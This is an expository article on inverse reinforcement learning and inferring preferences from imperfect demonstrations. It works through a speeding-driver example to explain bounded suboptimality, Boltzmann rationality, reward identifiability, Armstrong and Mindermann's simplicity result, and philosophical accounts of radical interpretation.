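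*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) points out that rankings are little help when demonstrators are equally good but know different things. Other methods estimate each person's expertise, or how noisily each person acts, and adjust for it when they infer the reward function. Kim and colleagues object that these methods still tend to give a high reward to whatever the demonstrators did often. Consistency is also easy to mistake for skill. A driver who speeds on every trip is less noisy than one who speeds on 70 trips out of 100, but that does not make speeding right.

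Some recent robot policies learn from success and failure instead. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a method that the company Physical Intelligence used to teach robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso:

1. People label each run a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for each step before the end, with a large penalty if the run fails.
2. A *value function* learns to predict the remaining reward from any moment in a run, which mostly means predicting how soon the robot will succeed.
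3. The program computes each action's *advantage*, which is how much better the run went after the action than the value function had predicted.
4. The policy trains on good and bad actions alike, each with a label that states whether its advantage was above a threshold for the task. When the robot works, it receives the "positive" label and so produces actions of the better kind.

On the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The training data included the robots' own attempts as well as demonstrations, so the robots could improve on the speed and reliability of their human operators.

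The method's normative assumptions are in its labels. The reward favours speed, and in one test a folded shirt counted as a success only if its collar faced up. When an operator interrupts a run to correct the robot, the method always labels the correction positive, so it assumes competence in the corrections instead of the demonstrations. Amin and colleagues say this labelling is reasonable if "human experts always provide good corrective actions", though they also say that even experts cannot guarantee corrections of consistent quality.

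Knowing which runs succeeded does not guarantee improvement. In the 2021 study, two methods that used reward labels scored 14.0 and 0.7 per cent on the nut task with all six operators' data, while plain cloning scored 52.7 per cent. Later methods have made better use of mixed data. In *AWLS* (2026), every method got worse as the share of noisy demonstrations grew, but one that gave more weight to actions with a high advantage still outperformed cloning. The robot model π0.7 receives labels for the quality, speed and mistakes of its training data, according to *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026).

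### Bounds on how far each demonstrator falls short

Kim and colleagues propose a form of inverse reinforcement learning that does not need a ranking or an optimal demonstrator. Instead, someone declares a bound ε for each demonstrator, which limits how far that demonstrator falls short of the best policy under the true reward function. The method keeps every reward function compatible with all the bounds.

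Let d list how often a demonstrator takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less and the entries adding up to 1. The demonstrator's average reward under a reward function r is then r·d, the sum of each reward times its frequency. The shortfall is

SubOpt(r, d) = max r·d′ − r·d,

where the maximum is over the frequencies d′ that any policy could produce. This is regret on a per-step scale. Rewards cannot be negative and must add up to 1, because otherwise multiplying all of them by ten would multiply every shortfall by ten. For each demonstrator, the method collects the reward functions whose shortfall is at most ε, and then takes the intersection of these sets.

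The driver's reward is x for speeding and 1 − x for keeping to the limit. If speeding is better by D, the driver loses D on the 30 per cent of trips within the limit, so the shortfall averages 0.3D per trip. If keeping to the limit is better by D, the average shortfall is 0.7D. D cannot exceed 1.

| Declared bound | Speeding is better by at most | Speeding is worse by at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
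| 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.143 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

If the bound on the driver's loss is 0, the driver must find the two actions equally good, since they do both without any loss. With a bound of 0.7, the driver could have any preference between them.

A second driver can narrow the range if the same reward function is right for both. Suppose this driver speeds on 20 of 100 trips and also has a bound of 0.1. Then speeding can be better by at most 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, or worse by at most 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. With both drivers, speeding can be better by at most 0.125 or worse by at most 0.143.

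Kim and colleagues prove that, if the bounds are true, a learner can use demonstrators who are all far from optimal to identify reward functions under which the truly optimal policy is optimal or nearly so. For this to work, each seriously wrong reward function must violate at least one demonstrator's bound. In one test, a grid world had 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew the right action at only one of them. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method that fits one reward function to all the data, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

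In a second test, each of five demonstrators could use only one of five arithmetic tools. A language model trained with the bounds ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 63.7 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with all five. The standard method averaged 32.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The method still has to pick one reward function from the set. Kim and colleagues choose the one that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy believed to be much worse. For the first driver with a bound of 0.1, the choice of baseline determines whether speeding is rated better or worse. Speeding is better by 0.333 if the baseline speeds on half of its trips, but worse by 0.143 if the baseline always speeds.

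A false bound can also go unnoticed. A reward function that values all actions equally gives every demonstrator a shortfall of 0, so the set of compatible reward functions is never empty, however wrong the bounds are. If keeping to the limit is really worth 1 and speeding 0, the driver's shortfall is 0.7. A declared bound of 0.1 then excludes the true reward function but leaves a range of plausible-looking alternatives. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data, which requires someone to decide what counts as good performance.

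All these methods rely on some other judgement instead of assuming that the demonstrations are good. With voting, the engineer trusts the most common action. In T-REX, someone ranks the demonstrations. At Physical Intelligence, people decide which runs succeeded, and in Kim and colleagues' method, someone declares the bounds. These judgements are often easier to supply than good demonstrations, since a person who cannot make espresso can still tell whether the cup is full. For the driver, someone must decide how bad the speeding was, which the log of trips does not determine.

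## What does inverse reinforcement learning assume about how people choose?

Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning rely on a general assumption about how people act on what they want, rather than on anyone's judgment of particular demonstrators. Under the most popular version of this assumption, the driver's 100 trips imply that the driver values speeding more than keeping to the limit, and a machine that acts on this conclusion speeds on every trip.

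### Reasons to infer a reward

A reward function lets a machine plan for situations that the recordings do not cover, as when the robot chose its own route across a city. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) notes that it can also help with added constraints. For example, a driver's inferred preferences could guide the choice of a route that avoids motorways. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tentatively identifies the largest published application as the one in Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, which reflects how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. They reported that its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

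Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving to illustrate how hard it is to write a reward function by hand. They wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify one for "driving well", which involves speed, following distance, choice of lane and much else.

A machine can also use the reward function to outscore the demonstrator, but whether a higher score is a real improvement depends on the behavioural model used to infer the function.

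### Optimal choice and feature counts

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A reward function fits the demonstrations if, in every state, no action has a higher Q\* than the demonstrator's.

As with declared bounds, a reward function that gives the same number to everything always passes this test. Ng and Russell therefore suggested heuristics that favour reward functions under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. For the driver, strict optimality means that the two actions must be equally good, as a declared bound of 0 does.

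Abbeel and Ng assumed only that the expert is trying to maximise a reward, "without necessarily succeeding". They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of *features*, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car. The expected return of a policy π is then

V(π) = w · μ(π),

where w lists the unknown weights and μ(π) lists the policy's *feature counts*, the expected discounted total of each feature. Two policies with the same counts have the same return whatever the weights are, so a learner can match the expert's return without ever discovering the true reward. The algorithm works as follows:

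1. Start with any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if this margin is small enough.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

In the driver's case, let the only feature be 1 on a fast trip and 0 on a slow one, which gives the driver a feature count of 0.7. If the first policy never drives fast, the driver outscores it by the most when the feature has a positive weight, so the next policy always drives fast. No weight makes the driver score higher than both policies, so the algorithm stops.

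Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to use the learned policies. The program can choose at random between always speeding and never speeding at the start of each trip, picking the speeding policy with probability 0.7, which reproduces the driver's habit. Alternatively, the designer can examine the policies and "pick one with acceptable performance". At least one of them is as good as the driver under the true weight, but the designer cannot tell which from the log, so picking one involves a normative assumption.

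The choice of features matters too. If the true reward depends on something the features omit, such as the risk to cyclists, the learned policy may do worse than the expert. This gap can grow with the size of the omission.

In 2007, Umar Syed and Robert Schapire turned this problem into a game whose solution can be better than the demonstrator's policy. The learner chooses a policy, and an opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst beside the demonstrator's:

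max over π of min over w of w · (μ(π) − μ(demonstrator)).

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so the designer has to define each feature such that more of it is never bad. A policy with higher counts on every feature then beats the demonstrator under any weights. If speed is the only feature, the learner speeds on every trip and beats the driver by 0.3 per trip. If keeping to the limit is the only feature, the learner never speeds and beats the driver by 0.7 per trip. With both features, speeding more or less often than the driver's 70 per cent of trips does worse on one of them, so the learner copies the driver. The improvement depends on which features the designer counts as good, not on the driver's competence.

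### Boltzmann rationality

In *Boltzmann rationality*, people make mistakes, but costly mistakes are less likely than cheap ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in state s. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person almost always chooses the best action.

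If speeding is better than keeping to the limit by D, the formula makes the odds of speeding exp(βD). The driver's odds are 0.7 to 0.3, so

D = ln(0.7/0.3) / β.

This gives an advantage of 0.847 for β = 1 and 0.424 for β = 2. The log determines only the product of β and D, so a careless driver with a strong preference for speeding looks the same as a careful driver with a weaker one.

The value of β does not affect which action has the highest inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that assuming the wrong positive β still gives the right ranking of all policies, provided that the rest of the model is correct. But β matters when someone weighs the inferred reward against anything else. Suppose an engineer subtracts 0.6 from the inferred reward for every fast trip to account for the danger to other people. The machine will still speed if the engineer assumed β = 1, but will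 keep to the limit if they assumed β = 2.

Without such a penalty, a machine that maximises the inferred reward speeds on every trip, even though the driver sped on only 70 per cent of them. It would do the same if the driver had sped on only 51 trips out of 100, because the inferred advantage of speeding, 0.040 for β = 1, would still be positive. A clone that always takes its most probable action also speeds every time, but Boltzmann rationality provides a reason to do so, because it assumes that the driver prefers to speed and that the 30 slow trips were errors.

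*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combines a formula of this kind with prior knowledge to calculate a probability for each possible reward function. Suppose an engineer considers only two possibilities, that the reward for speeding is 0.847 higher or 0.847 lower than the reward for keeping to the limit, and starts out 99.9 per cent sure that it is lower. With β = 1, each fast trip multiplies the odds that speeding is better by 7/3, and each slow trip divides them by the same amount. After 70 fast trips and 30 slow ones, the odds are about 500 billion to 1 that the driver prefers speeding. A driver who wanted to keep to the limit but misread the speedometer on 70 trips would produce the same odds. More trips make the engineer surer without testing the assumption that the driver's usual choice is the better one for the driver.

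### What the slow trips could mean

Ziebart and colleagues arrived at a similar formula in 2008, in work on the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Many policies can match a demonstrator's feature counts, and their *maximum entropy* method selects the most random of them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that the aim is to commit to no more structure than the data require. In a later version, the demonstrator behaves as if maximising the reward plus a randomness bonus of α times the entropy of the choice. For a single decision, this gives the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/α.

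The two models differ when a task has several steps. A Boltzmann-rational person judges each action as if all their later choices will be perfect, while the maximum entropy model allows for randomness in those choices. Skalse and Abate give the example of choosing between a direct train and a route that is slightly faster if the traveller makes every connection. A traveller who might miss a connection has a reason to take the direct train.

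Economists had already derived the same probabilities from a different account of behaviour. In their *dynamic discrete choice* models, which date from the 1980s, the value of each action includes an extra amount known only to the person choosing. The person always chooses the best action, but the choices look random to the researcher. If these hidden amounts follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities take the Boltzmann form.

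We can infer an average advantage of 0.847 from the driver's log under all three accounts, but each explains the slow trips differently. The table compares the average value per trip by the driver's own standard, assuming that β = 1 and that keeping to the limit has an average value of 0.

| Why the driver sometimes kept to the limit | Driver | Machine that always speeds | Machine that speeds at random on 70 per cent of trips |
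|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.593 | 0.847 | 0.593 |
| Reasons missing from the log | 1.204 | 0.847 | 0.593 |
| A taste for variety | 1.204 | 0.847 | 1.204 |

The machine that always speeds improves on the driver only if the slow trips were errors. If the driver slowed down for good reasons, such as ice or a nervous passenger, the machine does worse than the driver by 0.357 per trip. Always speeding is still the best it can do without knowing those reasons, so adding a sensor would help more than adjusting the policy. If the driver values variety for its own sake, the machine should speed on 70 per cent of trips, as the driver does.

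*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* expresses doubt that people care about the entropy of their choices, and a preference for speeding at random does seem far-fetched. Researchers can use maximum entropy as a cautious way to fit data without assuming that anyone has such a preference. But they would still have to decide whether the slow trips were errors before claiming that a machine that always speeds serves the driver better.

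### Ambiguity under a correct behavioural model

Even if the driver is Boltzmann-rational and the engineer knows β, many reward functions explain the driver's behaviour equally well. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann policy exactly when they differ by *potential shaping*, a redistribution of reward among the possible outcomes of an action, or both. They prove the same for the later maximum entropy model.

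Potential shaping adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can assign any number to each state. Suppose γ = 0.9 and Φ is 10 at a toll plaza and 0 everywhere else. The driver gains 9 on entering the plaza and loses 10 on leaving it one step later, a loss that is worth 9 at the time of entry. The two cancel out, so the driver's choices cannot reveal whether these extra rewards exist. Adding the same constant to every reward is a special case, with Φ equal in all states.

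Redistributing reward between an action and its possible results matters when those results are uncertain. One driver might value speeding at 0.847 and not mind being fined. Another might value speeding at 1.847, value a fine at −10, and expect to be fined on one in ten fast trips, so that speeding is also worth 1.847 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.847 on average. With β = 1, both drivers speed on 70 per cent of trips.

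Demonstrations also cannot distinguish a reward function from the same function multiplied by a positive number if β is unknown or the behavioural model assumes optimal choice. Optimal choices also reveal less than Boltzmann-rational choices. They can show which policies are best but, except in the simplest environments, not how the other policies rank. A Boltzmann-rational person's mistakes are informative because their frequency shows how much reward each one loses.

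If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the environment stays the same, this ambiguity doesn't matter, because all the reward functions that fit rank every policy identically. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that one of them is the logarithm of the demonstrator's choice probabilities. In the driver's case, speeding scores ln 0.7 = −0.357 and keeping to the limit scores ln 0.3 = −1.204, a difference of 0.847. An engineer could calculate this difference from a cloned policy without running any IRL algorithm, and only the behavioural model justifies treating it as a measure of what the driver wants.

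The ambiguity becomes serious when someone uses the inferred reward in a new environment, which was a main reason for inferring it. If a machine used the toll-plaza reward with γ = 0.5, it would gain 9 on entering and lose the equivalent of 5 on leaving, so it might make a detour to collect the difference. Skalse and Abate prove that after even a slight change in the discount factor or in the probabilities of actions' results, there is no general guarantee that the inferred reward will suit the new environment, because some reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well then differ as much as their measure allows.

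This is a worst-case result, and additional assumptions can make transfer work. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot that lost the use of two legs after training. A policy trained only by imitation failed completely. A method designed to separate the reward from the effects of the environment produced a reward that the robot could use to learn a new way to crawl. The method's theoretical guarantee requires that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that the reward depends only on the state.

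Observing the same person in several environments can also reduce the ambiguity. If police patrols increase until drivers expect a fine on three in ten fast trips, a driver who does not mind fines will still speed on 70 per cent of trips. For the driver who loses 10 with each fine, speeding is now worse than keeping to the limit by 1.153, and the rate falls to about 24 per cent. The same article cites a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the effects of actions differ sufficiently between them. Combining the observations requires the stability assumption, because a driver who became more cautious for some other reason would also slow down.

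Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming a value for the reward of one action in each state, such as zero for doing nothing. If that value is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still incorrectly predict how people will respond to a new situation.

### Imitating someone and learning what they want

Engineers who use IRL for imitation need a reward function that leads to good behaviour. Skalse and Abate point out that it does not have to match the demonstrator's intentions, and the guarantee for matching feature counts does not require this either. If a reward inferred from the driver's log makes a car always break the speed limit, the engineers can see this in a road test and discard the reward. They need a standard of good driving for the test, but getting the driver's motives wrong may do no harm.

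Another use of IRL is to find out what someone wants, which Ramachandran and Amir call preference elicitation. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a robot that must maximise a person's reward function without initially knowing what it is. When IRL is used this way, a mistake about the person's motives makes the result wrong.

Suppose the driver who misreads the speedometer buys a driving assistant that learns preferences from past trips. The assistant infers an advantage of 0.847 for speeding and sets the cruise control above the limit, the opposite of what the driver wants. A road test would show only that the car goes at the speed the assistant chose. Only the competence assumption, which is false for this driver, linked the fast trips to a wish to speed.

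Economists rely on the same assumption when they use dynamic discrete choice models to judge whether a policy would make people better off. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 study in which Gillingham and colleagues inferred Danish consumers' preferences from how they bought and traded cars. They concluded that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would make most Danes better off, increase revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. If many Danes regularly bought cars that served them badly, the forecasts of sales, revenue and emissions could still be right, but the conclusion that most people would be better off could be wrong, because the researchers treated what people bought as evidence of what was good for them.

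## Can behaviour alone show what a person wants?

An engineer who assumes the wrong model of how people choose can misjudge what they want, as in the example of the driver who misreads the speedometer. Learning the model from the same observations does not remove this risk, because Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone, however much of it we observe, cannot determine both how the driver chooses and what the driver wants. They also argue that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

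### Two unknowns and one policy

Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, and p is a *planner*, a behavioural model that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner therefore includes all the person's skill, false beliefs and biases. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for R. A pair is *compatible* with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

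They assume that the observer already knows π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching the person for longer would add nothing. To keep the notation simple, they also assume that the person always does the same thing in the same situation, so the driver in our example now speeds on all 100 trips.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) first proves that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p, which maps rewards to policies, satisfies p(R) = π. The proof chooses the planner that returns π whatever the reward. If a driver has a planner that returns speeding whatever the reward, their speeding doesn't show whether they want to arrive early, obey the law or collect fines.

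That planner is absurd as a model of human psychology, but less extreme planners also fit the behaviour. A driver who wants to keep to the limit but whose speedometer always reads 10 km/h too low also speeds on every trip.

When the behavioural model is known, observing the same person in several environments can reduce the remaining ambiguity about what they want. More environments may not help when the model is unknown, because the complete policy already covers all of them.

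### How badly a machine can go wrong

When the reward is unknown, a machine might still search for a cautious policy that does tolerably well whatever the reward is. A theorem by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, limits how much this caution can achieve. They study machines whose reward signal may be faulty, such as a house robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. If any fault is possible, the robot has no way to determine whether the reading for showering or the reading for baking cakes is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people by treating behaviour as the distorted signal and the planner as the source of the distortion.

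Let π now be the machine's policy. The theorem is

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst regret that any policy could have. The proof pairs each reward function R, with values between 0 and 1, with its opposite, 1 − R:

1. Suppose the machine earns a total of G under R over t steps. Under the opposite reward it earns t − G.
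2. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn under R. The machine's regret under R is M − G. Under the opposite reward the best possible total is t − m, so its regret is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.
3. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more.
4. M − m is also the largest regret possible under R. Choosing the R for which it is greatest gives the theorem.

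Suppose a machine speeds with probability q on the driver's road. If keeping to the limit earns a reward of 1 and speeding earns 0, its expected regret per trip is q. If the rewards are swapped, its expected regret is 1 − q. Deciding by coin toss (q = 0.5) guarantees an expected regret of at most 0.5, and no other policy guarantees less.

This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show how likely it is. An engineer who is 99 per cent sure that the driver wants to arrive early can expect little regret from a machine that speeds. But that confidence must come from something other than the driver's policy. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft thought this part added little to the earlier theorem and advised them to emphasise simplicity.

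### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

Scientists can always find many hypotheses that fit their data, and they usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program in a given computer language that produces a description of something. One common rule halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit. We might hope that bizarre explanations of the driver need longer programs than sensible ones.

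They construct three pairs, which they call degenerate, to show that this hope fails:

- *Indifferent*: the planner returns π whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- *Greedy*: the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- *Anti-greedy*: the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

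All three fit the driver who always speeds, but they give a machine different instructions.

| Pair | Reward for speeding | Reward for keeping to the limit | Machine that maximises the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Does either |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Always speeds |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Never speeds |

On a single road, the greedy pair's reward could look like an ordinary liking for speed. It looks much stranger when it has to cover everything the driver does, because it also rewards locking the keys in the car. A machine that maximises this reward copies the driver's every action, mistakes included, as a behavioural clone would.

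These pairs need few extra bits because each can be built by adding a few lines to the shortest program for any pair that fits the driver. Running that program's planner on its reward produces π. For the indifferent pair, the added lines define a planner that returns π whatever reward it is given, and set the reward to zero. For the greedy pair, they define a reward that scores an action 1 if it matches π, and a planner that loops over the actions to find the highest score. The anti-greedy pair needs the same lines plus two minus signs. These additions are the same length however complicated the person is. If the simplest pair took a million bits and the longest addition took 100, every degenerate pair would take at most 1,000,100 bits.

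Any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has a reversed version that fits equally well. Suppose p(R) is the observed policy, where R is the person's reward function and the planner p turns reward functions into policies. Define the planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p applied to −R also gives p(R). For example, the sensible explanation might be that a driver wants to arrive early and alive, but underestimates the risk of a crash. In the *sign-flipped* explanation, the driver wants to arrive late or die on the way, but consistently chooses the actions that suit someone with the opposite aims. A machine that served those wants would be extremely dangerous.

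Armstrong and Mindermann consider some repairs. They sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a combination that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half.

### What is proved and what is argued

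The proof shows that each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair that fits the policy, and that a sign-flipped pair differs in length from the original by at most c bits. The constant c is the number of bits a language needs for the extra steps, and a language is "reasonable" if c is intuitively small.

That condition matters because someone could invent a language in which the sensible account of the driver is the single symbol 0 and every other account is very long. Researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but anyone who adopted this one would be building their own view of what the driver wants into it.

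The reviewer also objected that the constant in the draft, c, could be large, and the published version still leaves its size to intuition. Under the rule that each extra bit halves an account's probability, a gap of only 10 bits makes one account 1,024 times as probable as another, so accounts of similar complexity can have very different probabilities. But which of two opposite accounts is shorter can depend on incidental features of the language, such as whether "find the highest" is shorter to write than "find the lowest", so the difference in length is a poor basis for judging whether the driver wants to live.

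Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this with three informal arguments rather than a proof. By "reasonable" they mean in line with human judgements about rationality, and they note that a formal definition would probably already solve the problem.

Human error is complicated, which makes it hard to tell from behaviour alone what a person wants. In experiments on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what someone wants would have to state the size of such errors in every situation.

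How behaviour is interpreted also depends on who is judging it. In a 1984 study by Joan Miller, American and Indian observers gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about the rational response to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. Choosing among these judgements seems to require information that the policy does not contain.

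They also point out that philosophers and economists have looked for a rule for inferring what people want from their behaviour, and none has found one that others accept.

The argument from intricacy shows only that the sensible account is long, as is any account that reproduces all of a person's behaviour. If the brain contained a set of goals and a separate process for pursuing them, a program that modelled both might be the shortest description of the behaviour. The argument from history would apply equally to physics, which is also unfinished, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The disagreement between observers is better evidence, because specifying the sensible pair requires information about what counts as a bias, while specifying the degenerate pairs does not.

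Physicists find useful laws even though they could also write down absurd "laws" that merely list everything that happens. But if two physical theories make the same predictions in all circumstances, an engineer can use either. The sensible and sign-flipped accounts of the driver also make the same predictions about the driver, but a machine would do opposite things depending on which account it followed.

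### Speech, brains and mutual understanding

Asking drivers what they want does not remove the ambiguity, because speaking is also behaviour, and a complete policy already includes the driver's answer to every question. Under the sign-flipped account, the driver wants to crash and, against their own interests, tells everyone that they want to get home safely. To rule this out, we have to assume that sincere statements usually match what people want. Almost everyone accepts that assumption, and it is probably right, but it does not come from the driver's behaviour.

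Evidence about what happens inside a person's head is a more serious challenge, since the theorems concern only the person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only with four tens. She calls his bet, which two different motives could explain. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, believe from his confident play that he has the tens, and want to flatter him by letting him win.

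If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. That would tell us which of the two motives she had, provided that the variable named "chance of winning" really represents that. Brains have no labelled variables, so a neuroscientist who finds a signal that rises before each call has to decide whether it represents a desire, a prediction or a habit.

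Cognitive science offers another possible constraint. Some researchers explain biases as a good use of limited mental effort in the environments where human minds evolved. This explanation would make some planners more plausible than others. Armstrong and Mindermann think using it this way would be extremely difficult. They add that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

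The most natural objection is that people work out what others want quite well every day. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too, so they think people must share normative assumptions. They chose the word "normative" because these assumptions include beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They compare judging someone's rationality to social skill, which feels simple to people but is very hard to program.

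This is a good reply to anyone who thinks behaviour alone shows what a person wants. It does not show that the shared assumptions are true, since everyone could agree and still be wrong.

The assumptions need not be long or complicated. Armstrong later argued this with an example in which an observer can inspect an agent's program. The observer looks for one component that scores each possible history and another that uses those scores to choose actions, then reports the first component as the reward. This rule is short even if the reward is very complex. An observer who applied it to a human brain would find no such components and would report a reward of zero. Nobody has yet written a rule that works for humans, which would have to include facts about how human minds work, but Armstrong sees no reason why it should be as complex as the wants it extracts.

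### Interpreting Karl

Philosophers had discussed a closely related problem decades earlier. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl, including how he moves, but nothing about his mind. The task is to work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts could determine the mental ones, and is not offering a practical method.

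Lewis answers that we rely on a common-sense theory of persons, and he lists six principles from it. Two of them concern beliefs and desires directly. The *Rationalization Principle* requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. The *Principle of Charity* requires us to represent Karl as believing and desiring what we think he ought to. Lewis adds that we should allow for Karl's history, so we should not attribute to him beliefs he has had no reason to form, and we should accept that his upbringing may have taught him to like raw eel.

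These principles exclude the pairs that simplicity could not rule out. The indifferent pair gives the driver no reason to speed, and the anti-greedy and sign-flipped pairs give the driver good reasons to do something else. The greedy pair is perfectly rational, because every action is best for a person who wants to do exactly what they do. Only charity excludes it, because nobody we understand has that as their basic desire.

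Donald Davidson, from whom Lewis takes much of this, worked on a version of the problem in which the unknowns are a speaker's beliefs and the meanings of their words. *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) starts from the point that an interpreter of an unknown language cannot know in detail what its speakers believe. The interpreter must therefore work out both together, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer must work out both a planner and a reward. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should look for a reading on which the speaker is consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

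Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is the practice of predicting something by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us predict what bears will do as the climate changes, and the bear need not have anything like that sentence in its head.

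For all three philosophers, treating someone as mostly rational is part of what it means to say that they want anything. If they are right, even a careful engineer could not leave out the competence assumption. If everything a driver did defeated certain aims, we would have no grounds for saying that the driver had those aims, and so no grounds for calling the driver irrational for failing to achieve them.

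Even if we charitably assume that people are mostly rational, they can still misread a speedometer every day, and we can't use that assumption to identify which of their actions are mistakes.

### What remains open even for a rational agent

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that even a perfectly rational person's choices do not determine what that person believes and desires. They examine Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, on which both Lewis and Davidson relied. In that theory, choices reveal only the product of how probable someone thinks an outcome is and how much they value it.

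Suppose two drivers both value speeding at 2. The first counts a fine as a loss of 10 and expects one on 1 trip in 10. The second counts a fine as a loss of 5 and expects one on 1 trip in 5. Each expects to gain 2 and lose 1 by speeding, so both speed. If a driving assistant knows that the true chance of a fine is 1 in 4, it should keep to the limit for the first driver, whose expected loss is 2.5, and speed for the second, whose expected loss is 1.25. But it can't tell from their past choices on this road which driver is which.

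Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find that the theories that avoid this problem either set conditions for preferences that no ordinary person meets, or require information that an interpreter could not get from the physical facts alone. They are arguing against the claim that physical facts fix all mental facts, and they assume throughout that people have definite beliefs and desires.

Bellot and colleagues find a similar limit on predicting AI systems. They make the generous assumptions that the agent picks the best action according to its own model of cause and effect, that the observer can see the outcomes the agent values, and that the agent's model is correct about the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was observed. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. In the observed data, treatment A works for 60 per cent of patients and treatment B for 40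 per cent, so the system prefers A.

The system then moves to a clinic where a second drug sets every patient's blood pressure to one level. Only 40 per cent of the original patients had that level naturally, and the data do not show how the other 60 per cent would respond to either treatment at that level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit the observed data equally well. In one, A would work for 80 per cent of patients at the new clinic and B for 20 per cent; in the other, A would work for 40 per cent and B for 80 per cent. An observer cannot tell which model the system has, or therefore which treatment it will choose.

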